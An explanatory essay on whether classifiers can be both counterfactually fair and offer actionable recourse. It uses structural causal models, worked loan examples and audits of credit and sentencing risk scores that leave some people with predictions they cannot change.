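# Counterfactual fairness and recourse: can a classifier be fair and still give actionable advice?

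## What do counterfactual fairness and recourse each ask of a classifier?

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, programs that take recorded features of a person, such as income or repayment history, and return a favourable or unfavourable decision. Counterfactual fairness and recourse are two standards for judging them. A classifier is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different protected group, such as another sex or ethnicity. It provides recourse if people it turns down can reverse the decision through actions open to them. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the fairness standard, and *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) turned recourse into a formal problem for machine learning. Most later researchers worked on only one of the two.

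Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She believes the bank would have approved her had she been a man, and she objects that nobody has told her what to do to get a different answer next time. The bank could resolve either complaint without resolving the other. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) opens with a similar case, in which a 28-year-old software engineer fails to get a mortgage and wants to know why and what she can do about it. A bank could answer both of her questions in full and still treat women worse than men, because neither question is about discrimination.

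### Reasoning about what did not happen

Counterfactual fairness concerns what a bank would decide if an applicant belonged to a different group, and recourse concerns what it would decide if she did something she has not yet done. Both require a model of how her features come about, because changing one feature usually changes others.

The standard tool is a structural causal model, which consists of observed variables, background variables and a set of equations. Each equation computes one observed variable from its direct causes and a background variable. The background variable stands for all other influences on the observed variable, and nothing in the model causes it. The equations can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A feature is a descendant of the protected attribute if arrows lead from the attribute to the feature, either directly or through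 other features.

Take a bank that records only income and group membership. The protected attribute A is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and income X, in thousands, follows the equation

X = 40 + 10A + U

Being in the group with A = 1 adds ten thousand a year to income. The background variable U accounts for the rest of income, such as the effects of training, hours and luck. Income is a descendant of A, but U is not.

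An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) stress in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that this differs from selecting people who already have that value. If a common cause influences both the variable and the outcome, those people will also differ from everyone else in other ways.

A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person, in three steps. Say the applicant has A = 0 and earns 35.

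1. Abduction infers her background variable from what the bank has on record: 35 = 40 + 0 + U, so U = −5.
2. Action performs the intervention, here setting A to 1.
3. Prediction recomputes everything downstream with U held at −5: 40 + 10 − 5 = 45.

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) calls the person who earns 45 her "counterfactual twin". The shared value of U makes the twin the same person. In many models the record does not determine a single value of U, so abduction gives a probability distribution over U, and prediction gives a distribution over the twin's income.

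### Counterfactual fairness

Write Ŷ(a) for the decision a classifier would return with the protected attribute set to a and everything downstream recomputed. Kusner and colleagues call the classifier counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible decision y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides use the same evidence about the same person and differ only in the intervention. When that evidence fixes the background variables exactly, as it does for the bank, the condition reduces to giving a person and their counterfactual twin the same decision.

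The most obvious policy, a blind rule that approves anyone who earns at least 40 regardless of group, fails this test because it rejects the applicant, at 35, and approves her twin, at 45. A fair rule has to subtract the ten thousand that comes with group membership, so it approves when X − 10A ≥ 40. Substituting the income equation reduces this to U ≥ 0, which does not depend on A.

| Person | A | U | Income | Blind rule (X ≥ 40) | Fair rule (X − 10A ≥ 40) |
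|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0 | −5 | 35 | rejects | rejects |
| Her counterfactual twin | 1 | −5 | 45 | approves | rejects |
| Another member of her group | 0 | 5 | 45 | approves | approves |

The fair rule does not help this applicant. Both rules refuse her, and the only difference is that the fair rule also refuses her twin. In the bottom two rows, two people with the same income receive different decisions. Counterfactual fairness allows this because they are not twins, since one reached 45 with the help of group membership and the other without it. Kusner and colleagues make this point with an almost identical equation, X = A + U, to separate their definition from comparisons between different people who share the same features.

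They also explain why the rule has to use the protected attribute to neutralise it. In their example, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a driver's car is red. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. A linear regression on car colour alone predicts more accidents for that group. A regression on colour and race together gives race a coefficient that exactly cancels its influence on colour, so the prediction depends on aggression alone. The −10A in the bank's fair rule cancels the protected attribute's influence in the same way. But if race also affected accident rates by some other path, the regression's predictions would include that effect and would no longer be counterfactually fair.

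A safer route is to build the classifier only from non-descendants of A, which a lemma in the same paper shows is enough for counterfactual fairness. Intervening on A changes only the descendants of A, so a decision computed from other inputs stays the same. A rule based on U is counterfactually fair for this reason, since background variables are non-descendants. A classifier that uses a descendant can also be counterfactually fair if the influence of A cancels overall, as it does in X − 10A. Kusner and colleagues do not expect such cancellation in general, and they recommend building classifiers from non-descendants.

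It is hard to find features that sex and ethnicity do not influence, because both come early in life and affect much of what a bank or a university later records. Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. They judged that race and sex had influenced both the entrance-exam score and the earlier grade average, which left no observed feature that a fair predictor could use directly. They therefore built one predictor on a hidden variable, "knowledge", that they assumed to lie behind all the scores, and another on the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) was 0.929 for the first and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model with every feature, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The loss of accuracy is modest, but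 whether the two predictors are fair depends on whether the assumed causal model is right, which cannot be determined from the data.

A perfectly accurate classifier can still violate counterfactual fairness. If prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, and people out of work default more often, then group membership is a cause of default, and a flawless prediction of default will differ between a person and their twin. If U has the same distribution in both groups, the bank's fair rule also satisfies demographic parity, a much simpler criterion that requires approving the same share of each group. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the two criteria are close to equivalent in general, whereas Kusner and colleagues derive parity only where the observed features determine the background variables.

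### Recourse as a minimum-cost problem

The applicant's other complaint takes the classifier as given and asks what she can do about it. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable features, those that the person can change by their own action. Let x be her current features, h the classifier, δ a change to her features and F(x) the set of changes feasible for someone in her position. Her best option solves

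minimise cost(δ; x) subject to h(x + δ) = approve and δ in F(x)

F(x) sets most of the practical limits on what a person can change. It excludes changes to age and ethnicity. Some features can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Others, such as the number of credit cards, change only in whole steps. For linear classifiers, Ustun and colleagues use integer programming, a search method that either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. A less thorough search may find no action even when one exists. They collect the solutions into a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each win approval. One item in their hypothetical example is to go from five credit cards to three.

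The cost function must put changes in debt and schooling on a comparable scale. For audits, Ustun and colleagues measure each change in percentiles of the population and use the largest as the cost of the action. If the lowest cost is 0.25, any action that works must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. They tried this measure on credit-card records of 30,000 people, fitting logistic regressions with increasingly strong penalties that removed features from the model. The error rate hardly changed, so a lender who chose a model on accuracy alone would not have seen that the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and that some people lost recourse altogether.

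### Why a counterfactual explanation is not yet advice

Much of the work on recourse starts from the counterfactual explanation, which is the set of features closest to the applicant's own that would have won approval. The formula above comes close to treating this explanation as advice, since it adds δ to the features she acts on and assumes that all the others stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that an explanation tells people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there", and they show that using it as advice can fail when features influence one another.

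Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and the applicant scores $200,000. Explanations that change one feature at a time point to a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

Abduction gives U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance rises to $28,000 without further effort, and the score is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. The explanation gave $25,000 because it left out the effect of salary on savings. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the score directly and $1.50 through savings.

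That applicant would only have worked harder than necessary, but advice taken from an explanation can also fail outright. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that wants a better rice yield and learns from an explanation that a paddy at a higher altitude would provide it. The explanation was based on the temperature staying the same, but moving uphill lowers it, so the predicted yield may not improve at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on an explanation can guarantee the predicted result only when the features acted on have no descendants.

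Their remedy is to search over interventions in a causal model instead of over feature values. Write x(θ, u) for the features the person would have after action θ, computed by abduction, action and prediction with her own background variables u. The recourse problem becomes

minimise cost(θ; x) subject to h(x(θ, u)) = approve and θ in F(x)

The minimum is her cost of recourse. When no feature influences another, this reduces to the earlier problem. In a test on German credit data, the older method's advice to a 32-year-old man was, in effect, to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which the model predicted would also shorten his repayment period. By the paper's measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, the older advice took on average 39 per cent more effort under a logistic regression and 65 per cent more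 under a decision tree. Karimi and colleagues prove that the easiest intervention never takes more effort than a feasible action taken from an explanation, so the direction of the gap is expected. Its size is less certain because it depends on linear equations that they fitted to the data and on a scale that trades a year of waiting against a smaller loan.

The causal version also makes distinctions that the simpler one cannot. People can't set their own credit score, so it is not actionable, but it can still change when their salary or savings change. The causal version also distinguishes hard interventions, which set a feature to a fixed value and cut it off from its usual causes, from shift interventions, which add an amount and leave those causes at work. Someone who borrows from family to top up a bank balance while still saving from each pay cheque has made a shift intervention. Treating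 it as a hard one would mean assuming that they stop saving.

All this requires knowledge that lenders rarely have. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action has downstream effects, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true structural equations, however much data they collect. That may be one reason why the vast majority of the more than fifty technical papers in the survey by Karimi and colleagues produce explanations rather than recommendations.

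### Where the two standards can collide

Counterfactual fairness and causal recourse use the same three steps, but fairness requires the decision to stay the same after an intervention on the protected attribute, while recourse requires it to change after an intervention on something the person can act on. These requirements are easy to reconcile when the protected attribute has no influence on the actionable features. In the bank's model, it influences income, the one feature an applicant might hope to raise, and this can cause problems in three ways.

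The surest way to make a classifier counterfactually fair is to restrict it to features that are not descendants of the protected attribute A. The applicant may be unable to change any of those features, in which case a rejection would be fair but no advice could help her reverse it.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a counterfactually fair classifier can still impose unequal costs of recourse, both between groups and between a person and their counterfactual twin (the same person, had their protected attribute been different). Statistical corrections don't guarantee fair recourse either. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) finds on credit data that making approval rates fairer does not directly make recourse fairer.

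Counterfactual fairness may not last after people act on a refusal. A person and their counterfactual twin may both be refused and respond with the same effort. If group membership affects how much that effort achieves, their features can change by different amounts, and the same classifier may then approve one and reject the other.

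## Can a counterfactually fair classifier leave people with nothing they can change?

It can, and a short argument shows when. Suppose that

1. the classifier uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute A, which may include background variables;
2. every actionable feature is a descendant of A;
3. acting leaves a person's background variables as they were.

If a rejected applicant can directly change only descendants of A, no action can change the decision. Her action may also alter features downstream of the ones she changes, but those are descendants of A too, and the classifier uses none of them. It may use background variables, but her action doesn't change those. The classifier therefore receives the same inputs as before and returns the same decision.

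The form of the classifier makes no difference, since both a linear score and a neural network give the same output for the same input. No θ in F(x) satisfies the condition h(x(θ, u)) = approve, so the recourse problem has no minimum. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that a recourse problem can have no solution, one or several, and they ask that an algorithm report when there is none.

The bank's fair rule approves applicants with U ≥ 0, and the rejected applicant earns 35 and has U = −5. If she doubled her income to 70 and the bank kept using the U it first inferred for her, it would reject her again. Structural causal models ordinarily represent actions this way, with U beyond her influence, though that may seem odd here because U stands partly for training and hours.

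### Fair rules that use a descendant

As the bank's rule showed, a classifier can use a descendant of A and still be counterfactually fair if the influence of A cancels out. Whether people have recourse can depend on how the bank writes that rule. The bank can write it as X − 10A ≥ 40, which takes income as an input, or as U ≥ 0, which does not. X − 10A equals 40 + U for everyone who has not yet acted, so both versions make the same decisions about those people, and both are counterfactually fair.

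If the applicant raises her income from 35 to 40, the version written with income now approves her, but the version written with U still refuses her because U is still −5. An auditor with a complete list of past decisions could not tell which version the bank was using, and so could not tell whether rejected applicants had recourse.

The version with income works only if the bank knows the size of the group effect. Suppose the true effect is 8 and the bank still subtracts 10. The rule then approves people with A = 0 when U is at least 0, but people with A = 1 only when U is at least 2. Of two counterfactual twins with U = 1, the one with A = 0 would be approved and the one with A = 1 rejected.

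A classifier can also use a descendant of A and remain counterfactually fair if changing A never moves anyone across the cut-off. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example in which group membership changes the size of a person's income score but never its sign, and the classifier uses only the sign. They add that this generally works only for deterministic rules. A logistic regression returns a probability of approval that depends on how far above or below the cut-off a person is. If a person and their twin are at different distances from it, they get different probabilities, but counterfactual fairness requires the same probability for both.

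There are other ways to use descendants of A. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) builds a predictor from the values a person's features would take in each group. For the bank's applicant, those values are 35 and 45. Her twin has the same pair, so any rule based on the pair treats them alike. Kusner and colleagues also mention path-specific versions of their standard, which permit some descendants as inputs.

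So a bank can meet the standard and still use some features that A influences. But it has a practical reason to avoid them. The bank needs only the causal graph, meaning which features influence which, to restrict a classifier to observed non-descendants of A. To cancel A's influence, it needs the equations that describe how features influence each other, and few lenders could defend theirs in detail.

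### What sex, age and nationality influence

Whether every actionable feature descends from A depends on which attributes count as protected and what they influence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues provide a test case with the Adult dataset, a standard set of more than 45,000 records used to predict income. They treat sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (American or not) as protected. The other five features are marital status, education, type of employer, occupation and weekly hours. Their causal graph comes from earlier fairness research by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser.

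In that graph, arrows lead from all three protected attributes to marital status and education. The counterfactual twins that the model generates show that these attributes also affect the other three features. For example, one person in the data is a married, non-American woman aged 38 or over. She finished high school and works 25 hours a week in sales without pay. The model predicts that if she had been an American man in the same age band, she would have had at least some college education and worked 36.2 hours a week as a cleaner for a private employer.

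All five features are therefore descendants of A, so a classifier restricted to non-descendants would have no observed inputs. It could give everyone the same decision or use background variables inferred from the record. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat every feature except marital status as actionable. But if a lender built its classifier on the background variables and held them fixed, nobody it rejected could do anything to change the decision. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did not build such a classifier for these data. The one in their case study uses all five features and leaves out only the three protected attributes.

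The graph is an assumption, and someone could dispute particular arrows. But leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than including it, because it means that sex, for example, has no influence on weekly hours. Kusner and colleagues were in the same position with their law-school data. Lenders record more than five features, but many of those an applicant could change still depend on A through money. Anyone can ask for a smaller loan or offer a larger deposit, but both usually depend on income, which depends on sex.

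Protecting more attributes makes this problem worse, because each new one can add descendants but can't remove any. Kusner and colleagues suggest also protecting a mother's race if it influences her child's race. Every feature that the mother's race influences would then be a descendant of a protected attribute.

In their simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues avoided the problem by design. They gave each simulated person three features and made sure that one of them, X₂, did not depend on A so that, as their appendix explains, the classifiers restricted to fair inputs would always have at least one actionable variable. Their main guarantee does not rule out the problem. They prove that if a classifier uses only non-descendants of A, and if a person and their twin have the same feasible actions at the same costs, then the cost of recourse is the same for both. A classifier also treats the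 two equally if it offers neither of them any way to reverse a rejection.

### What it costs to have one feature left

A single actionable non-descendant is enough to defeat the argument, but relying on it can be expensive. For their simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues report only how recourse costs differ between groups and between twins, not the costs themselves. Their equations are simple enough to work them out. In their linear model, A is −1 or 1 and

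X₁ = 0.5A + U₁

X₂ = U₂

X₃ = 0.5(A + X₁ − X₂) + U₃

Each background variable follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person whose score X₁ − X₂ + X₃ is above zero is more likely than not to merit approval, so an accurate classifier uses zero as its approval threshold.

Suppose someone's score is 3 points too low. Raising X₁ by 1 adds 1 point directly and another 0.5 through its effect on X₃. Lowering X₂ by 1 also adds 1.5, so she can close the gap by doing both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define the cost of recourse as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √2, or about 1.41. No hard intervention achieves a shorter distance. Changing X₁ or X₂ alone would require a distance of 2, and changing X₃ alone would require 3. With shift interventions, she could change X₃ directly while it still responds to X₁ and X₂, which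 would reduce the distance to 1.28.

Substituting the equations into the score shows what a fair classifier has to discard:

X₁ − X₂ + X₃ = 1.25A + 1.5U₁ − 1.5X₂ + U₃

A counterfactually fair classifier can keep every term on the right-hand side except 1.25A, which leaves it using X₂, U₁ and U₃. Raising X₁ no longer helps, because the classifier uses U₁ instead, and raising X₁ does not change U₁. Someone 3 points short on this score has to lower X₂ by 2, at a cost of 2, which is 41 per cent more than before. That is a change of two standard deviations, about the distance from the middle of the population to the lowest 2 per cent.

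| Classifier | Features she can use | Cheapest action if 3 points short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on X₁, X₂ and X₃ | X₁, X₂, X₃ | raise X₁ by 1, lower X₂ by 1 | 1.41 |
| Fair, on X₂, U₁ and U₃ | X₂ | lower X₂ by 2 | 2 |
| Fair, on U₁ and U₃ only | none | none | no recourse |

The comparison is between people equally far from approval under each classifier. The same person will usually be at a different distance, because the fair score removes the advantage or disadvantage that came with A. Someone 3 points short on the ordinary score is 4.25 points short on the fair one if A = 1, and her cost rises from 1.41 to 2.83. If A = −1, she is only 1.75 points short and her cost falls to 1.17. For people in the disadvantaged group who are this far from approval, the correction lowers the cost by more than the loss of X₁ raises it.

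These figures also assume that X₂ can move as far as necessary. If nobody could lower it by more than 1.5, a person 3 points short on the fair score would again have no recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) states more generally that, for models that predict from examples supplied with the query, one actionable feature gives everyone recourse if features have no limits. But if all features have limits, a single feature that nobody can change may be enough to deny some people recourse.

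### Fixed predictions in ordinary classifiers

Real features have limits, and even a classifier that nobody has tried to make fair can give people decisions they cannot change by any feasible action. Researchers call these fixed predictions. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) introduced recourse verification, a procedure for finding them.

Their illustration has two yes-or-no features, whether an applicant has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both can go from no to yes but never back. In the invented data, 15 applicants with a yes on both features repay and 27 do not, while in every other group most repay. The most accurate classifier therefore rejects only the applicants with a yes on both. None of these 42 people can change their answers to get approved, including the 15 who would have repaid.

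For real data, Kothari and colleagues compute each person's reachable set, which is every combination of feature values the person could reach from their current one. An integer program finds a feasible action, rules it out and searches again until no actions remain. The auditor then runs the classifier on every point in the set. If it rejects them all, the person cannot change the prediction. The reachable sets do not depend on the classifier, so an auditor can reuse them for any model. The method requires discrete features, so Kothari and colleagues divided continuous ones into bands.

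They applied it to logistic regression, XGBoost and random forest models on three credit datasets. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of rejected people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
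| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures probably underestimate how many people are stuck in practice, because Kothari and colleagues imposed only constraints that apply to everyone, such as requiring more years at an address to come with the same increase in age. Individual applicants will have further constraints of their own. The figures also vary considerably between models that predict equally well. On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have spared some applicants a fixed prediction just by choosing XGBoost.

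Less thorough checks miss most of the people who have no recourse. When Kothari and colleagues required only that some features change in one direction and in whole steps, the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues appeared to find recourse for about 99 per cent of the people whom the logistic regression rejected on the home-equity data. In fact, 22.2 per cent had none. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, gave impossible advice to 42.1 per cent of the people whom XGBoost rejected on the same data.

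Kothari and colleagues also prove a guarantee that an auditor can check without running the classifier. Suppose that 10 per cent of the good borrowers in a dataset have features that the applicant could reach. A classifier that leaves her no way to be approved must reject all of these borrowers, so any classifier that wrongly rejects fewer than 10 per cent of good borrowers leaves her a way to be approved.

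Kothari and colleagues study access to credit and do not compare protected groups. They hold protected attributes fixed only because no sensible advice would ask someone to change them. They did not set out to audit counterfactually fair classifiers, so their percentages are not estimates for such a classifier. The German data still give some idea of how few actionable features one may have. Kothari and colleagues count nine of the 36 features as actionable, including having a guarantor and having a savings account. A fair classifier restricted to non-descendants of sex, age and nationality would lose any of the nine that those attributes influence.

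Later work relates more directly to discrimination. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) look for regions of the feature space where nobody has recourse. Their method, ReVer, applies to linear classifiers and searches for the largest box (a range for each feature) in which every prediction is fixed. It proves each result by finding weights that combine the constraints into a contradiction, which shows that no action can satisfy them all. ReVer requires the classifier and a description of the people the classifier applies to, but no personal data.

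They divided the people in each dataset into groups that shared characteristics nobody can change, such as age and sex. In the Give Me Some Credit data, nobody had recourse in 18.3 per cent of 715 groups. In the home-equity data, checking the training records one by one suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6 per cent of 155 groups, but ReVer could certify this for only 54.2 per cent. The difference came from plausible applicants missing from the training data.

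Lawless and colleagues also audited a risk score that Pennsylvania developed for criminal sentencing. The score adds up points for 37 features, including age and sex, and classifies offenders with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. The researchers held age and sex fixed and let everything else change, including criminal history. Using ReVer, they found two groups, defined by age and sex alone, whose members could never be low-risk. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Responsiveness Verification* that the score predicts every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record.

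Here the unfairness itself prevents people from changing their predictions. If the twin of even one of these young men, say an older woman, counts as low-risk, then the score violates counterfactual fairness. Removing age and sex would help, but criminal history is very probably a descendant of both, since young men are arrested more often than older women. A classifier restricted to non-descendants would therefore also have to drop criminal history, and with it the features that the audit allowed defendants to change. Counterfactual fairness thus removes one cause of fixed predictions, direct reliance on characteristics that nobody can change, but can introduce another by excluding features that people can change.

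Cheon and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of 29,400 defendants from New York State, using models that predicted rearrest within three years. They sampled reachable points at random instead of listing them all, which let them handle continuous features and actions with uncertain side effects. They assumed that defendants could reduce their prior arrests to zero and take part in more programmes, but that demographic and sentence features could not change. The test found 5,084 fixed predictions. This is 17.3 per cent of all defendants, although the paper's text gives it as the share of those predicted to reoffend.

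To find the cause, Cheon and colleagues lifted one constraint at a time. Letting age at release or the record of drug abuse change gave the most people a way to get a better prediction, which suggests that the model relied on these more than on criminal history. Their test is weaker than a full enumeration because it counts a prediction as fixed when fewer than 1 per cent of feasible actions would change it. Concluding this with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 299 sampled points per person. Someone with one unusual way to get a better prediction could still be among the 5,084.

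In another experiment, Cheon and colleagues deliberately produced fixed predictions for detecting automated accounts, since a platform does not want the operators of such accounts to be able to reverse its decision. With an ordinary model, chosen for accuracy, account holders could manipulate 60 per cent of predictions. Cheon and colleagues then trained 370 models using only features that account holders could not change. The share fell to zero, but accuracy also fell considerably. A lender that builds a classifier only from features its applicants cannot control also gives them predictions they cannot change, even if it does not intend to.

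Auditors who find fixed predictions can ask for a different model, and some researchers now build recourse into models from the start. *CERBO* (2026) changes boosted decision tree models so that recourse exists for a requested share of people, and certifies the result. Such methods need at least one input that applicants can affect. If a fair classifier has no such input, retraining it can help rejected people only by approving more of them outright.

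## Does a person's own effort count under a counterfactually fair classifier?

The argument that fairness can leave people with nothing to change assumed that their actions don't alter their background variables. That assumption affects whether earning more can help the bank's rejected applicant, who earns 35 and has U = −5. Earning more can't help her if U is a fixed trait, but it can if the bank recalculates U from her new income. If some of what U stands for, such as luck or hours worked, changes before she reapplies, neither result is guaranteed.

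### U as a fixed trait

Causal recourse ordinarily holds U fixed, and von Kügelgen and colleagues treat every background variable as non-actionable in their simulations. A rule that requires U ≥ 0 therefore still rejects the applicant after she raises her income to 40. Her action replaces the income equation, so her new income carries no information about U. Holding U fixed is a modelling choice, and *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which vary a person's background conditions and keep the protected attribute unchanged.

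The choice makes most sense when U is a trait that causes both the recorded features and the outcome, such as the hidden "knowledge" in the law-school study by Kusner and colleagues. Someone who takes a coaching course and gets a higher entrance-exam score may know no more law than before, so a school that wants to predict grades has good reason to discount the gain.

In lending, by contrast, if the applicant earns 5,000 more a year, she has 5,000 more to repay a loan with, whatever her initial U. A rule that holds U at −5 ignores a probable fall in the risk of lending to her. So for credit, the model that gives her the least encouraging answer is also a poor description of who will repay.

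### U recomputed from the latest record

A bank can't observe U, so it uses a formula to estimate it from the person's record, as X − 40 − 10A. Kusner and colleagues built their law-school predictor in the same way, from residuals, the parts of the scores that race and sex did not predict. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) calls training on such residuals the standard way to build a counterfactually fair classifier. The method in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also infers a hidden ability from the students' records.

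If the applicant reapplies with an income of 40, the formula gives 40 − 40 − 0 = 0, and the bank approves her. Her counterfactual twin, who has A = 1 and earns 45, needs 50, because 50 − 40 − 10 = 0. Both therefore have recourse, and each needs to earn 5 more. The two versions of the bank's rule, X − 10A ≥ 40 and U ≥ 0, give different decisions only if the bank keeps the old value of U.

But the estimate no longer equals her U. Both were −5 before she acted, and now the estimate is 0 while U is still −5 in the causal model. The estimate is calculated from income and A, so it is free of A's influence only as long as the income equation holds, and her action may stop it from holding.

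Recomputing can also overrate people. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that screens software engineers. Whether an applicant is qualified depends on having a degree and on autonomy, an unobserved trait spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but among people without a degree only the qualified ones are. The company rejects applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less.

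Suppose they all follow the company's advice and get a degree. Their records now look the same as those of earlier graduates, 55 per cent of whom are qualified. Of the people who followed the advice, only the roughly 18 per cent with autonomy above 0.45 have become qualified. The degree helped those people, but a degree earned after a rejection isn't evidence of the same autonomy as it is in earlier graduates.

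### The same raise or the same salary

Whether the recomputed rule stays fair depends on what people do. The results below follow from the bank's invented income equation, not from a published source.

A shift intervention that adds δ to income makes income 40 + 10A + U + δ. The bank subtracts 10A to get 40 + U + δ, so it approves anyone with U + δ ≥ 0. This condition does not depend on group membership, so the rule is still counterfactually fair.

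A hard intervention sets income to a fixed salary s, whatever A and U are. The bank still subtracts 10A, so it approves when s − 10A ≥ 40. People with A = 0 therefore need a salary of at least 40, and people with A = 1 need at least 50. If both twins get the same salary, and it is at least 40 but below 50, the bank approves the twin with A = 0 and rejects the twin with A = 1.

| What the applicant and her twin each do | Her income (A = 0) | Her twin's income (A = 1) | X − 10A for her | X − 10A for her twin | Decision |
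|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 45 | 35 | 35 | rejects both |
| Earn 5 more | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 | approves both |
| Take a job that pays 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | approves only her |
| Get a 12 per cent raise | 39.2 | 50.4 | 39.2 | 40.4 | approves only her twin |

In the third row, two people do the same job for the same pay, and the bank approves only the one with A = 0. It subtracts 10 from the other's salary to remove an advantage that this salary does not contain. The rejected twin already earned 45 and gained nothing by moving, but that does not justify the decision, because the bank would still reject her if the job paid 48 and she gained 3. The last row has the opposite problem. A percentage raise is worth more to the person who started with more, so the twin with the group advantage reaches the approval threshold first.

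Most real jobs fall between a fixed salary and a fixed raise. If the new employer still pays people with A = 1 more for the same work, but only by 4, the rule subtracts 6 too much. The rule stays fair only if the gap at the new job is exactly the 10 the bank assumes. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* warns that bias may persist if the inferred ability remains entangled with the protected attribute. Here the applicant entangles them by changing jobs, even though the bank's model was right when it first assessed her.

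It would be easy to conclude that hard interventions are the problem because they cut income off from its causes. The definition in Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, shows why that isn't quite right. They write an action as setting a feature to its current value plus θ. Formally this is a hard intervention, but with θ = 5 it takes the applicant to 40 and her twin to 50, and the bank treats them alike. The unfairness arises because people who started from different incomes end up with the same one. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had another reason for writing actions this way. With a fixed target for every feature, an error in a person's record would have no effect on the predicted result.)

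People can't always choose which kind of intervention they make. Karimi and colleagues give the examples of a dose of insulin, which can only be a shift because it adds to whatever the body produces, and an amputation, which can only be a hard intervention. They say the modeler should decide which kind applies to each feature before searching for advice.

The bank could repair its rule by asking how each applicant's income is set. If a published pay scale sets the salary, the bank would subtract nothing and approve both people at 45. But it would then need evidence about every applicant's job, and it might reject one person with A = 1 who earns 45 while approving another with the same salary. The bank could instead keep everyone's old U, which would treat twins alike after any action but give neither of them recourse. This analysis doesn't address whether a lender may lawfully require an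 income of 40 from one group and 50 from another.

### When circumstances change between attempts

So far, only the applicant's income has changed. In reality, she may need a year to find better work, and other things in her life will change during that year. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) argues that recourse models may worsen inequality if they ignore time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a bank that promises a customer a loan if he saves a certain amount. By the time he has saved it, his working hours have fallen slightly, and the classifier still predicts that he will default. They prove that, under common assumptions, the successful action that takes the least effort can fail after an arbitrarily small change in the person's features, because it only just brings the person to the threshold.

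In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) account for changes between attempts by splitting each background variable in the causal model into a part that stays with the person and a part that is redrawn before the next attempt. Earlier causal methods are the special case in which nothing is redrawn.

Their example is a student who fails an exam and can take it again two weeks later. Her score is

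T = X + 2U₁ − U₂ + U₃

where X is 1 if she goes to the teaching assistants' office hours and 0 if she doesn't, and U₁, U₂ and U₃ are her ability, stress and sleep. Each of the three follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pass mark is 1. She stayed away from office hours and scored 0, and her teachers advise her to attend.

If all three background variables stay the same, attending raises her score to exactly 1, and she passes. If ability stays the same but stress and sleep are redrawn, her next score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, so her chance of passing is one half. That is the chance given what her teachers can observe. If they somehow knew that her ability was 1, it would be about 92 per cent. (Plečko and colleagues print 0.76 for this figure, but that doesn't follow from their own equation, in which ability counts double.)

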